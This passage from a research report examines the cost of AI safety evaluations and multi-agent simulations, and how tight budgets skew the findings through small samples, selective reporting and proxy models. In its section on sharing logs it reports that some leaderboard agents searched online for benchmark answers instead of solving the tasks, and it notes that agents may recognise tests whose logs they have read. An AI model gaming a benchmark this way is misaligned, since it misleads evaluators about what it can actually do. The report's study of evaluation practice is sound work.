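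*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, estimates that running the leaderboard's evaluations eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000. That is eight times the $40,000 reported in the leaderboard's own paper. The article is less accurate when it says the $40,000 paid for single runs of 81 pairs of model and benchmark, because Kapoor and colleagues also varied the reasoning settings and the software around the models. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project.

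*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reached a total of $46,000 by adding up the leaderboard's own published costs, which had grown since the original paper. The article wrongly describes this as the cost of an "independent reproduction". The paper's author, Ndzomga, is also one of the leaderboard's authors. The figure is still useful as a more recent total, covering 242 passes through a benchmark at an average of $190 each.

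Costs vary widely around those averages. One agent on the web-browsing benchmark cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A group can therefore save more by choosing its model and software well than by getting a discount.

### What different budgets buy

The table shows how many simulations each of four budgets would buy on GPT-6 Astra. It uses the earlier estimates of $50 for a CIVA-sized run and $134 for the ten-agent, 100-turn example with caching, both without reasoning tokens.

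| Budget | CIVA-sized runs | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fails | Ten-agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (largest OpenAI research credit) | 20 | 14% | 7 |
| $3,737 (CIVA's bill) | 74 | 4% | 27 |
| $40,000 (the leaderboard) | 800 | 0.4% | 298 |
| $320,000 (the leaderboard, eight times) | 6,400 | 0.05% | 2,388 |

An individual with $1,000 can look for common failures but can't show that a failure is rare. A university group with CIVA's budget can do somewhat better. However, distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes 392 runs, which would cost $19,600 on this model.

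Government institutes can afford larger evaluations. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets, one attempt at a hacking task could use up to $400 of input tokens at Claude Opus 5.5's uncached price. But the EvalEval Coalition lists safety institutes, along with academics and journalists, among the evaluators now limited by money rather than technical ability.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, attribute the rise of specialist testing companies such as Artificial Analysis to the cost of independent benchmarking, and note that these companies share only part of their data. They also report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The entire CIVA study cost only slightly more than one of those tasks.

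For the largest developers, the price of tokens is hardly a limit. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $320,000 is about four minutes' spending. Most of that money goes to training models and serving customers, not to testing. A developer still has to find staff and free chips, but it can afford to run 6,400 simulations if it decides to.

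### Different prices for the same work

List prices are also a poor guide to what researchers pay. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of real news to agents that had to forecast 330 events. Its main tests measured one agent's forecasting skill at a time, not safety, but they were about as long as many social simulations. One run with GPT-5.5 took 3,700 turns and 12.4 million tokens.

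Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on monthly coding subscriptions, which cost about $220 each. They guess that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. If so, a group paying by the token would spend about $2,200 on work that fits into one month's subscription. They paid by the token for two other models, at about $50 a run for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 for Qwen3.6 Plus. They also needed a data-centre graphics card for the news search, and another model to check the answers at under $50 a run.

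A subscription is an unreliable basis for a safety study. The agents in FutureSim worked inside the companies' own coding tools, which suit a single agent that searches files and runs commands but may not suit ten agents that pass private messages under rules the researchers wrote. A company can also change its usage limits between runs. Because a flat fee produces no bill for each run, other groups can't easily work out what a replication would cost.

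### Credits from the companies under test

Several developers give researchers free use of their models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year on any of its publicly available models. Applicants must work for a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI selects projects partly by how well they fit the programme's research priorities. Researchers who need more credits have to apply again.

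Anthropic offers free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, but according to its help page, the offer doesn't include access to unreleased or experimental models. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* invites academic staff and PhD students to apply for credits and higher limits on how fast they can send requests. Higher limits matter for simulations because many agents may call the model at once.

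OpenAI reviews applications for credits only in March, June, September and December, and the credits arrive four to six weeks later. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. A researcher who applied just after that month's review would have to wait for December's and might not start until late January. By mid-November, Epoch AI was already testing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Larger awards tie the researcher more closely to the company. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and whose priorities include safety evaluation and the oversight of agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive a stipend, computing support, credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but no access to internal systems.

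All these schemes leave the company in control of the test. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to safety researchers, and its FAQ has an entry for people who think the company banned them because of their research. A simulation in which agents plan fraud or violence could plausibly trigger a ban. Credits also work only on the donor's models, so a group that compares three companies' models needs three grants or its own money. Even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had support from Princeton and two foundations, used credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models.

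### Why the price trends seem to disagree

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year two years later.

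Gundlach and colleagues used data from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell somewhat more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. But the cost of running whichever model scored best rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example of how both can happen, the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. The size of the rise is uncertain because the estimate is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

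*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides a third estimate, based on 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token. The quality-adjusted figure is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and it changed by two-thirds when Zhu excluded those that may have leaked into training data.

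The 13-fold fall comes largely from switching to a newer, cheaper model that scores as well as the old one. Someone testing the safety of a particular model can't switch, because a cheaper model with the same exam score is only a proxy for it. A given model's own price usually changes little, though Kapoor and colleagues say the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.

### A fixed simulation and a moving target

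The ten-agent, 100-turn example costs $34 to run on Claude Opus 5.5 with caching. If a research group can use any model of similar ability, and the price of that ability falls 13-fold a year, the same run will cost about $2.60 in a year and $0.20 in two. If the price falls only 5-fold a year, the run will cost $6.80 in a year and $1.36 in two.

Suppose the group wants to test next year's best model, which costs as much per token as Opus 5.5 does today. The model can handle longer and more complicated jobs, so the group doubles both the number of agents and the number of turns to reflect how companies will use it.

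| Simulation | Cost today | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 100 turns, any model as able as Opus 5.5 | $34 | $2.60 |
| 10 agents, 100 turns, newest model | $34 | $34 |
| 20 agents, 200 turns, newest model | $413 | $413 |

The larger run processes 1.6 billion input tokens instead of 101 million. Token prices would have to fall 12-fold to bring its cost back to $34, and longer reasoning before each action would raise the cost again. The doubling is an assumption, and a group that studies price-fixing between two sellers has no reason to add 18 more.

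Prices for leading models have moved in both directions. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues recorded prices of $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. At that month's prices, the tokens in an average CIVA run would have cost about $7 on GPT-5 and $75 on Opus 4.1. A year later, the same tokens cost about $50 on GPT-6 Astra and $40 on Claude Fable 5.2. The bill would have risen sevenfold for a group that always tests OpenAI's leading model and fallen by nearly half for one that always tests Anthropic's.

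Outsiders who want to test a model before its developer decides whether to release it need an invitation as well as money, because the public cannot yet buy access. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to test o3-mini and other models before release. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to review the researchers' prompts and the models' answers, and to end the researchers' access.

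Tests run later, at lower prices, still have some value. They can find failures in a model that companies still use, or show that an early result depended on too few runs. At current prices, repeating all 312 CIVA runs on GPT-6 Luna would cost about $155, so cost is a weak excuse for leaving an old finding unchecked. But the repeat would show only how Luna behaves, and could not undo a release decision made a year earlier.

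### Sharing logs

The EvalEval Coalition argues that the field wastes money because developers, academics, auditors and journalists each pay for nearly the same tests and then publish little more than a score. Its remedy is Every Eval Ever, a common format for results, with tools that convert logs from popular testing software, including Inspect AI. A group that finds the baseline results it needs in a shared collection can spend its money on new conditions.

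Researchers can also use old logs to answer new questions cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues published logs containing 2.5 billion tokens, which cost $40,000 to produce. Reading all of them once would cost about $250 on GPT-6 Luna, or $5,000 on Opus 5.5 with the batch discount. The researchers used a language model to search some of these capability-test logs for behaviour that the scores had missed. They found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which is evidence about safety that required no new runs.

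Using each result twice halves its cost per use, while shortening an agent benchmark cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, by the coalition's own figures. The coalition therefore goes too far when it claims that using each result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined. However, the shortening method, which comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, would suit safety work badly. It keeps the tasks that agents pass 30% to 70% of the time, because these best separate strong agents from weak ones, and so drops the scenarios that nearly always go well, which a study of rare failures needs.

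Logs record what happened under one setup, so they can't show what the agents would have done with a different rule or a different neighbour. A new model needs new runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so combining logs from different months is risky. Publishing logs can also spoil a test, because an agent that has read the logs of one collusion test may recognise the next. Some of the leaderboard's agents searched for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. A log of a multi-agent run is useful only if it includes each agent's private memory and the order in which messages arrived, which a format built for single-agent scores may not capture.

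### Discounts, open models and shared funds

Batch discounts would bring $320,000 down to $160,000 at best, and in simulations they help mainly with judging finished runs.

Researchers can study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without a company's permission. They can also keep exactly the same version for years and let others repeat the work. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models offered the best value at low and medium prices on a science exam, but that closed models had the top scores. In FutureSim, the open-weight models' forecasts were worse than making no forecast when the models were run with their standard software. Results from open-weight models are useful for understanding those models, which many companies use, but are weak evidence about the strongest closed ones.

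Running an open model also costs money. Luo's five-agent version of Agentopia took 33 to 40 hours per run on a consumer graphics card. At $1.50 an hour, the rate the EvalEval Coalition uses for a modest data-centre card, each run would cost $50 to $60, more than four times the average cost of a CIVA run. Using faster cards or doing several runs at once would lower that figure. Public computing schemes, such as the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, can cover this kind of cost because they mainly give researchers time on computers. But researchers can't run Claude or GPT-6 with computer time alone, because the companies keep the models' parameters private.

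Shared funding can pay for tests of closed models that are large enough to compare failure rates. Suppose ten university groups have $4,000 each. On Opus 5.5, each group can afford 200 CIVA-sized runs, too few to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. Together they can afford 2,000 runs, enough for five such comparisons. A public or charitable fund could also pay list prices, so that no group had to ask a developer for credits.

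Ten groups that share one simulation would also share any mistake in its design. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for their tests that one agent's software contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard its results. To reduce this risk, a joint fund should pay for several independently built versions of the simulation. The fund would still have to buy tokens from the companies whose models it tests, on their terms and after release, unless a company or a law gave it earlier access.

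## Do cost pressures skew which safety findings are produced?

Cost pressures probably do skew the findings, but published reviews have not measured by how much. The skew can go in either direction, since a cheap study can raise a false alarm or give false reassurance. Cost is also not the only cause, since some papers cite cost as the reason for gaps they could have filled for a few hundred dollars or for nothing.

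The table lists five ways cost could shape the findings, each graded by the evidence for it. "Measured" means researchers have observed the effect in data, "inferred" means it follows from arithmetic or related evidence, and "conjectured" means the case for it rests on motive or plausibility.

| Mechanism | Usual direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small studies exaggerate the differences they detect | False alarm | Inferred |
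| Small or cheap tests miss failures | False reassurance | Inferred for rare failures, measured in one single-agent study |
| Teams publish or promote their most dramatic runs | Usually false alarm | Conjectured, apart from individual cases |
| Readers take a cheap model's result as a verdict on its maker | Either | Measured in individual cases |
| Whoever pays influences the findings | Either | Conjectured |

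### How small studies exaggerate

Suppose a harmful outcome occurs in 10% of runs under one condition and 20% under another, and a group runs each condition ten times. Researchers often compare counts this small with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. At the usual 5% threshold, the observed gap must be at least 50 points to be significant, such as none out of ten against five out of ten. The true gap is 10 points, so any significant result overstates it at least fivefold.

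| Runs per condition | Smallest significant gap | Overstatement of a true 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 points | At least 8 times |
| 10 | 50 points | At least 5 times |
| 20 | 25 points | At least 2.5 times |
| 30 | 20 points | At least 2 times |

Only about 1.2% of the ten-run studies would reach significance, and those would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two conditions. The rest would find no significant difference, which readers may wrongly take as evidence that the conditions are equally safe.

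The exaggeration comes from publishing only the significant results. If every group published its estimate, the errors would roughly cancel out and the average gap would be close to 10 points. Selective publication matters much less for very large effects, such as the 76-point drop in cooperation that Ye and colleagues found when they changed a persona's layout, because these can reach significance without chance inflating the estimate.

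*The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation among agents under pressure to survive, used five seeds per setting. With so few runs, a yes-or-no outcome would have to differ by 80 percentage points between two settings to be statistically significant. The paper states that computing resources limited the choice of models, the agents' memory, the number of agents and rounds, and the number of repeats. It also notes that many values varied widely between runs, and presents its results as evidence of what could happen rather than firm conclusions about how language models behave.

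### One dramatic run out of many

Suppose 20 teams each run one simulation, and each simulation has a 5% chance of collapse. The chance that at least one team sees a collapse is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If exactly one team sees a collapse and only that team publishes, readers learn of a simulated society that collapsed in its only run. If all 20 publish, the combined estimate of the collapse rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%.

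One team can produce the same distortion by making 20 runs and reporting only the most striking one. Selection can also favour calm results. A company that wants a clean demonstration has a 95% chance of getting one on its first try. Emergence World shows how much press coverage one published run per town can get, but it doesn't show how many quieter simulations other teams left unpublished.

Choosing among runs can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used agents to play the control-room crews in the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The software could not read the results of eight of the 50 runs. Of the readable runs, ten of 23 for Three Mile Island and ten of 19 for Chernobyl met every criterion for matching the historical record.

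Xiao and colleagues report in their abstract that the simulated Three Mile Island crews took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in reality. But they averaged only the runs that passed, and a run could pass only if its delay was between 100 and 170 minutes. An average restricted to that range will tend to fall near its middle, 135 minutes, whatever happened in the other runs. Reporting the delays in all 23 readable runs would have required no extra compute.

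### Cheap models and company names

Press reports presented Emergence World as a ranking of companies, although its researchers had mostly chosen cheaper models. Scientific papers can also obscure which of a company's models was used. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviews simulations of human society, and its September 2026 revision covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. The reviewers used six models to judge the simulations' prompts and described all six as frontier models. Their column headings shorten Claude Sonnet 5 to "Claude-5" and Gemini 3.7 Flash to "Gemini-3.7", although neither is its maker's most expensive kind of model. The captions give the full names, but someone quoting a number could easily leave them out.

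The results of that review depended heavily on which model did the judging. When the task was to judge whether a prompt steered the agents towards the result the researchers were looking for, GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28% of the simulations as free of such steering, compared with 73% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A group that could pay for only one of these judges might have reported either that most simulations were steered or that most were not, depending on which it chose.

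### A false reassurance and a false alarm

In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) measured a false reassurance that could easily result from saving money. They tested single agents on customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. Their software repeatedly rewrote that model's instructions to make the customer harder to deal with, while keeping the customer's request honest and unchanged. For example, the customer might hold back a detail until late in the conversation.

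The measure was the chance that an agent would succeed on all four attempts at a task. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 retail tasks.

| Simulated customer | Chance of four successes |
|---|---|
| Standard | 29.6% |
| Tuned against GPT-5.4 nano | 26.4% |
| Tuned against Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.4% |
| Tuned against GPT-5.6 Sol itself | 11.2% |

A group that tuned its difficult customers on the two cheaper models would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle them. Finding the weakness required tuning them against Sol itself, which takes up to 1,000 conversations (up to 20 trials for each of 50 tasks), compared with the 250 valid conversations needed to measure the result. The failures were incomplete tasks rather than harmful acts, but a tester looking for harmful behaviour could also miss it by tuning on cheaper models to save money.

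Budget limits can cause false alarms. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how often single agents make false claims when answering biomedical questions. Two of their ten models scored 0.00 on questions that required writing code for an experiment. Both had exceeded the limit on tool calls, so their scores don't show that they are unable to write such code. Feng and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the scores, at a substantially higher cost.

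A zero caused by the limit is a false alarm if the evaluators want a useful scientific assistant, but it is false reassurance if they want to know whether a model can write code for a dangerous experiment.

### Who pays

A company that sells safeguards benefits from alarming results, as Emergence AI could from its simulated towns, while a model's developer benefits from reassuring ones. Funders can influence which findings are produced without altering any results, by choosing which questions to fund or by supplying free credits that work only on their own models.

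Downes and colleagues reviewed how well 28 simulation papers described their methods. They work for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to language models. When they rebuilt a published game, they replaced the original models with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they ran through Amazon's own service. They disclose the change of model as a limitation, and they may have made it only for convenience. Still, it shows how an employer's resources could affect which model a finding is about without affecting the conclusion.

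Public funding, such as the UK Research and Innovation support that Sharma and colleagues disclose, removes the commercial interest but not the pressure to find something publishable. To test whether funders skew the findings, researchers could compare studies of the same question funded by developers, safeguard vendors and public bodies. Until such a comparison exists, a funder's interest is a reason to check the design and logs closely, but not evidence that the result is wrong.

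### Is money the real reason?

Several groups say that cost shaped their work. Sharma and colleagues did not test agents with a large reasoning budget "due to cost considerations". More reasoning might help agents cope with difficult customers, and if so, the study overstates the problem for agents that reason at length. Xiao and colleagues chose 30 and 20 runs by weighing statistical coverage against computing cost. The PIMMUR reviewers repeated an experiment on how friendships form, but used 300 agents instead of 2,500 because they had the agents talk to one another. They found that the results were compatible with a power law, a pattern in which a few agents have very many friends. The smaller size weakens this finding because departures from a power law are harder to detect in a small network.

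The number of repeats in *SocioVerse2* also fits a cost explanation. In its set of classic simulations, the researchers ran the rule-based version ten times per task and each language model three times. In a study of segregation in Chicago, they used ten seeds for the rule-based versions and five for the main simulation. Rule-based agents need no paid model calls, so their runs are cheaper to repeat.

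Feng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that money is not the whole explanation. They published no error bars, citing the "prohibitive computational cost" of testing 10 models on 1,295 questions. Yet they report that the full evaluation cost about $350, or less than three cents for each of the 12,950 conversations. Repeating it four more times would have cost about $1,400.

One kind of error bar would have required no extra runs, because a single pass is enough to estimate how much a score could change with a different sample of questions. For a score near 75% on 800 questions, the 95% margin is about three points either way. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.7% on the protein questions and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 73.9%, so the data probably can't show which is better.

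Time might have been a greater obstacle than money, although the conversations were independent and could run in parallel. Each could last up to ten minutes, so running all 12,950 in sequence could take up to 90 days. Feng and colleagues also justify relying on single runs as established practice in large agent benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero where possible to make the scores more stable, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still vary at that setting. In their coding tests, repeated attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of the tokens.

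The nuclear control-room simulation also looks inexpensive. If three agents took 15 turns each, writing up to 800 tokens a turn and rereading the whole conversation each time, they would read about 0.8 million tokens in total. Even on Claude Opus 5.5, which costs more than the DeepSeek model that Xiao and colleagues used, this dialogue would cost about $4. Another 100 runs would cost roughly $400, excluding the role descriptions and the two models that supervised and scored the runs.

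Some of the most useful corrections need no extra tokens. In one experiment on fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits their existing beliefs. Cost cannot explain why that instruction was included, and when the PIMMUR reviewers deleted it, the share of agents who believed the fake story fell from 56% to 33%.

Older simulations also suggest that cheap runs don't guarantee careful work. The rule-based models that came before language-model agents could be slow to run, but they had no token costs. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that researchers could almost never replicate these models, and that some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

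Incentives may also affect which findings are produced. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a study of a simulated labour market, reports that its original submission included the main comparison, with ten runs per condition. The researchers added the prompt controls, robustness checks and tests of larger markets when they replied to reviewers. This suggests that they could afford the checks once publication was at stake, although this is only one paper.

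Money seems to matter most for long simulations with expensive models, while habit and incentives better explain missing error bars and controls in small studies. If money is the main constraint, studies should use more runs as the price of a given level of model ability falls. If they still use only three or five, habit is the more likely explanation.

### What reviews of the field have counted

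Reviews have documented poor reporting, but they have not linked it to cost. Of the papers that Downes and colleagues scored, 37% received the lowest mark for stating the number of repeats, and 93% did not report how often the software failed to read a model's answer. Such failures can remove a noticeable share of the evidence, as they did in eight of the 50 control-room runs. The percentages from Downes and colleagues are approximate because they rely on a single scorer.

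The much larger PIMMUR review found that 91% of papers broke at least one of its six principles of good design, such as giving agents a memory and not telling them how to behave. However, the principles do not cover the number of seeds or error bars. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that published scores for single agents often come from one trial. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* calls single runs a critical limitation of earlier social simulations.

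A smaller review, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), is more encouraging. It found that 20 of 21 papers had at least partly tested whether their results held when the prompt, model or settings changed, though nine varied only one of these. Eighteen limited their claims to general patterns in the group's behaviour and avoided precise numerical predictions.

None of these reviews compares the findings of cheap and expensive studies, so the overall skew remains unmeasured. Someone could start by recording the number of runs, the models and the size of each reported effect in the 350 papers in the PIMMUR review. If the papers average 30,000 tokens each, Opus 5.5 could read them all for about $42, although people would still need to check the results. Smaller effects in studies with more runs could mean that small studies exaggerate effects, or that researchers who expected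 small effects planned more runs.

### Preregistration, complete records and null results

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. For a simulation, the plan would state how many runs to do, what counts as failure, when to stop and how to treat broken runs. Writing it uses no tokens and takes perhaps a day or two. Having a published plan makes it harder to pick a dramatic outcome after reading the logs.

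The registered plan does not have to be perfect, because later changes can be recorded. The PIMMUR reviewers registered theirs in June 2026 and recorded five changes before screening papers. For example, their registered search terms had missed papers they already knew about, and one database could not run the search. Readers can use the record to judge whether a change could have affected the result. A group planning an expensive simulation can do a few cheap pilot runs before registering its plan.

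Preregistration alone does not stop journals from preferring significant results. A journal can remove this preference by accepting a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. This takes reviewers' time, and it works only if the planned study is large enough to be informative whether or not its results are significant.

Publishing every run prevents a team from showing only the most striking one. The runs are already paid for, and storage is cheap. The agents in all 312 CIVA runs wrote about 58 million tokens, or roughly 230 megabytes of plain text. Most of the effort is in organising the logs and removing anything sensitive. A team that can't publish full logs can still publish a table with one row per run, including the broken ones.

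Saved records let other people check an analysis cheaply. Feng and colleagues promise to release the complete records for all ten models so that others can recalculate the scores without paying for new runs. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents tested whether the conclusions of ten published empirical papers held up under other reasonable analyses. This cost $553 in total, with a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. The papers were not simulation studies, but a similar check on stored simulation results might cost about as much, and it could show whether a conclusion depends on how researchers analysed the runs.

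Writing up a null result takes little work compared with running the evaluation, and null results are more useful when combined. Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, but if 20 teams each report ten such runs of the same setup, the 200 runs together rule out rates above about 1.5%. Each team has to report its number of runs and describe its setup in enough detail for others to judge whether the results can be combined. Otherwise, 20 reports of "no failures found" could reassure readers far more than the evidence justifies.
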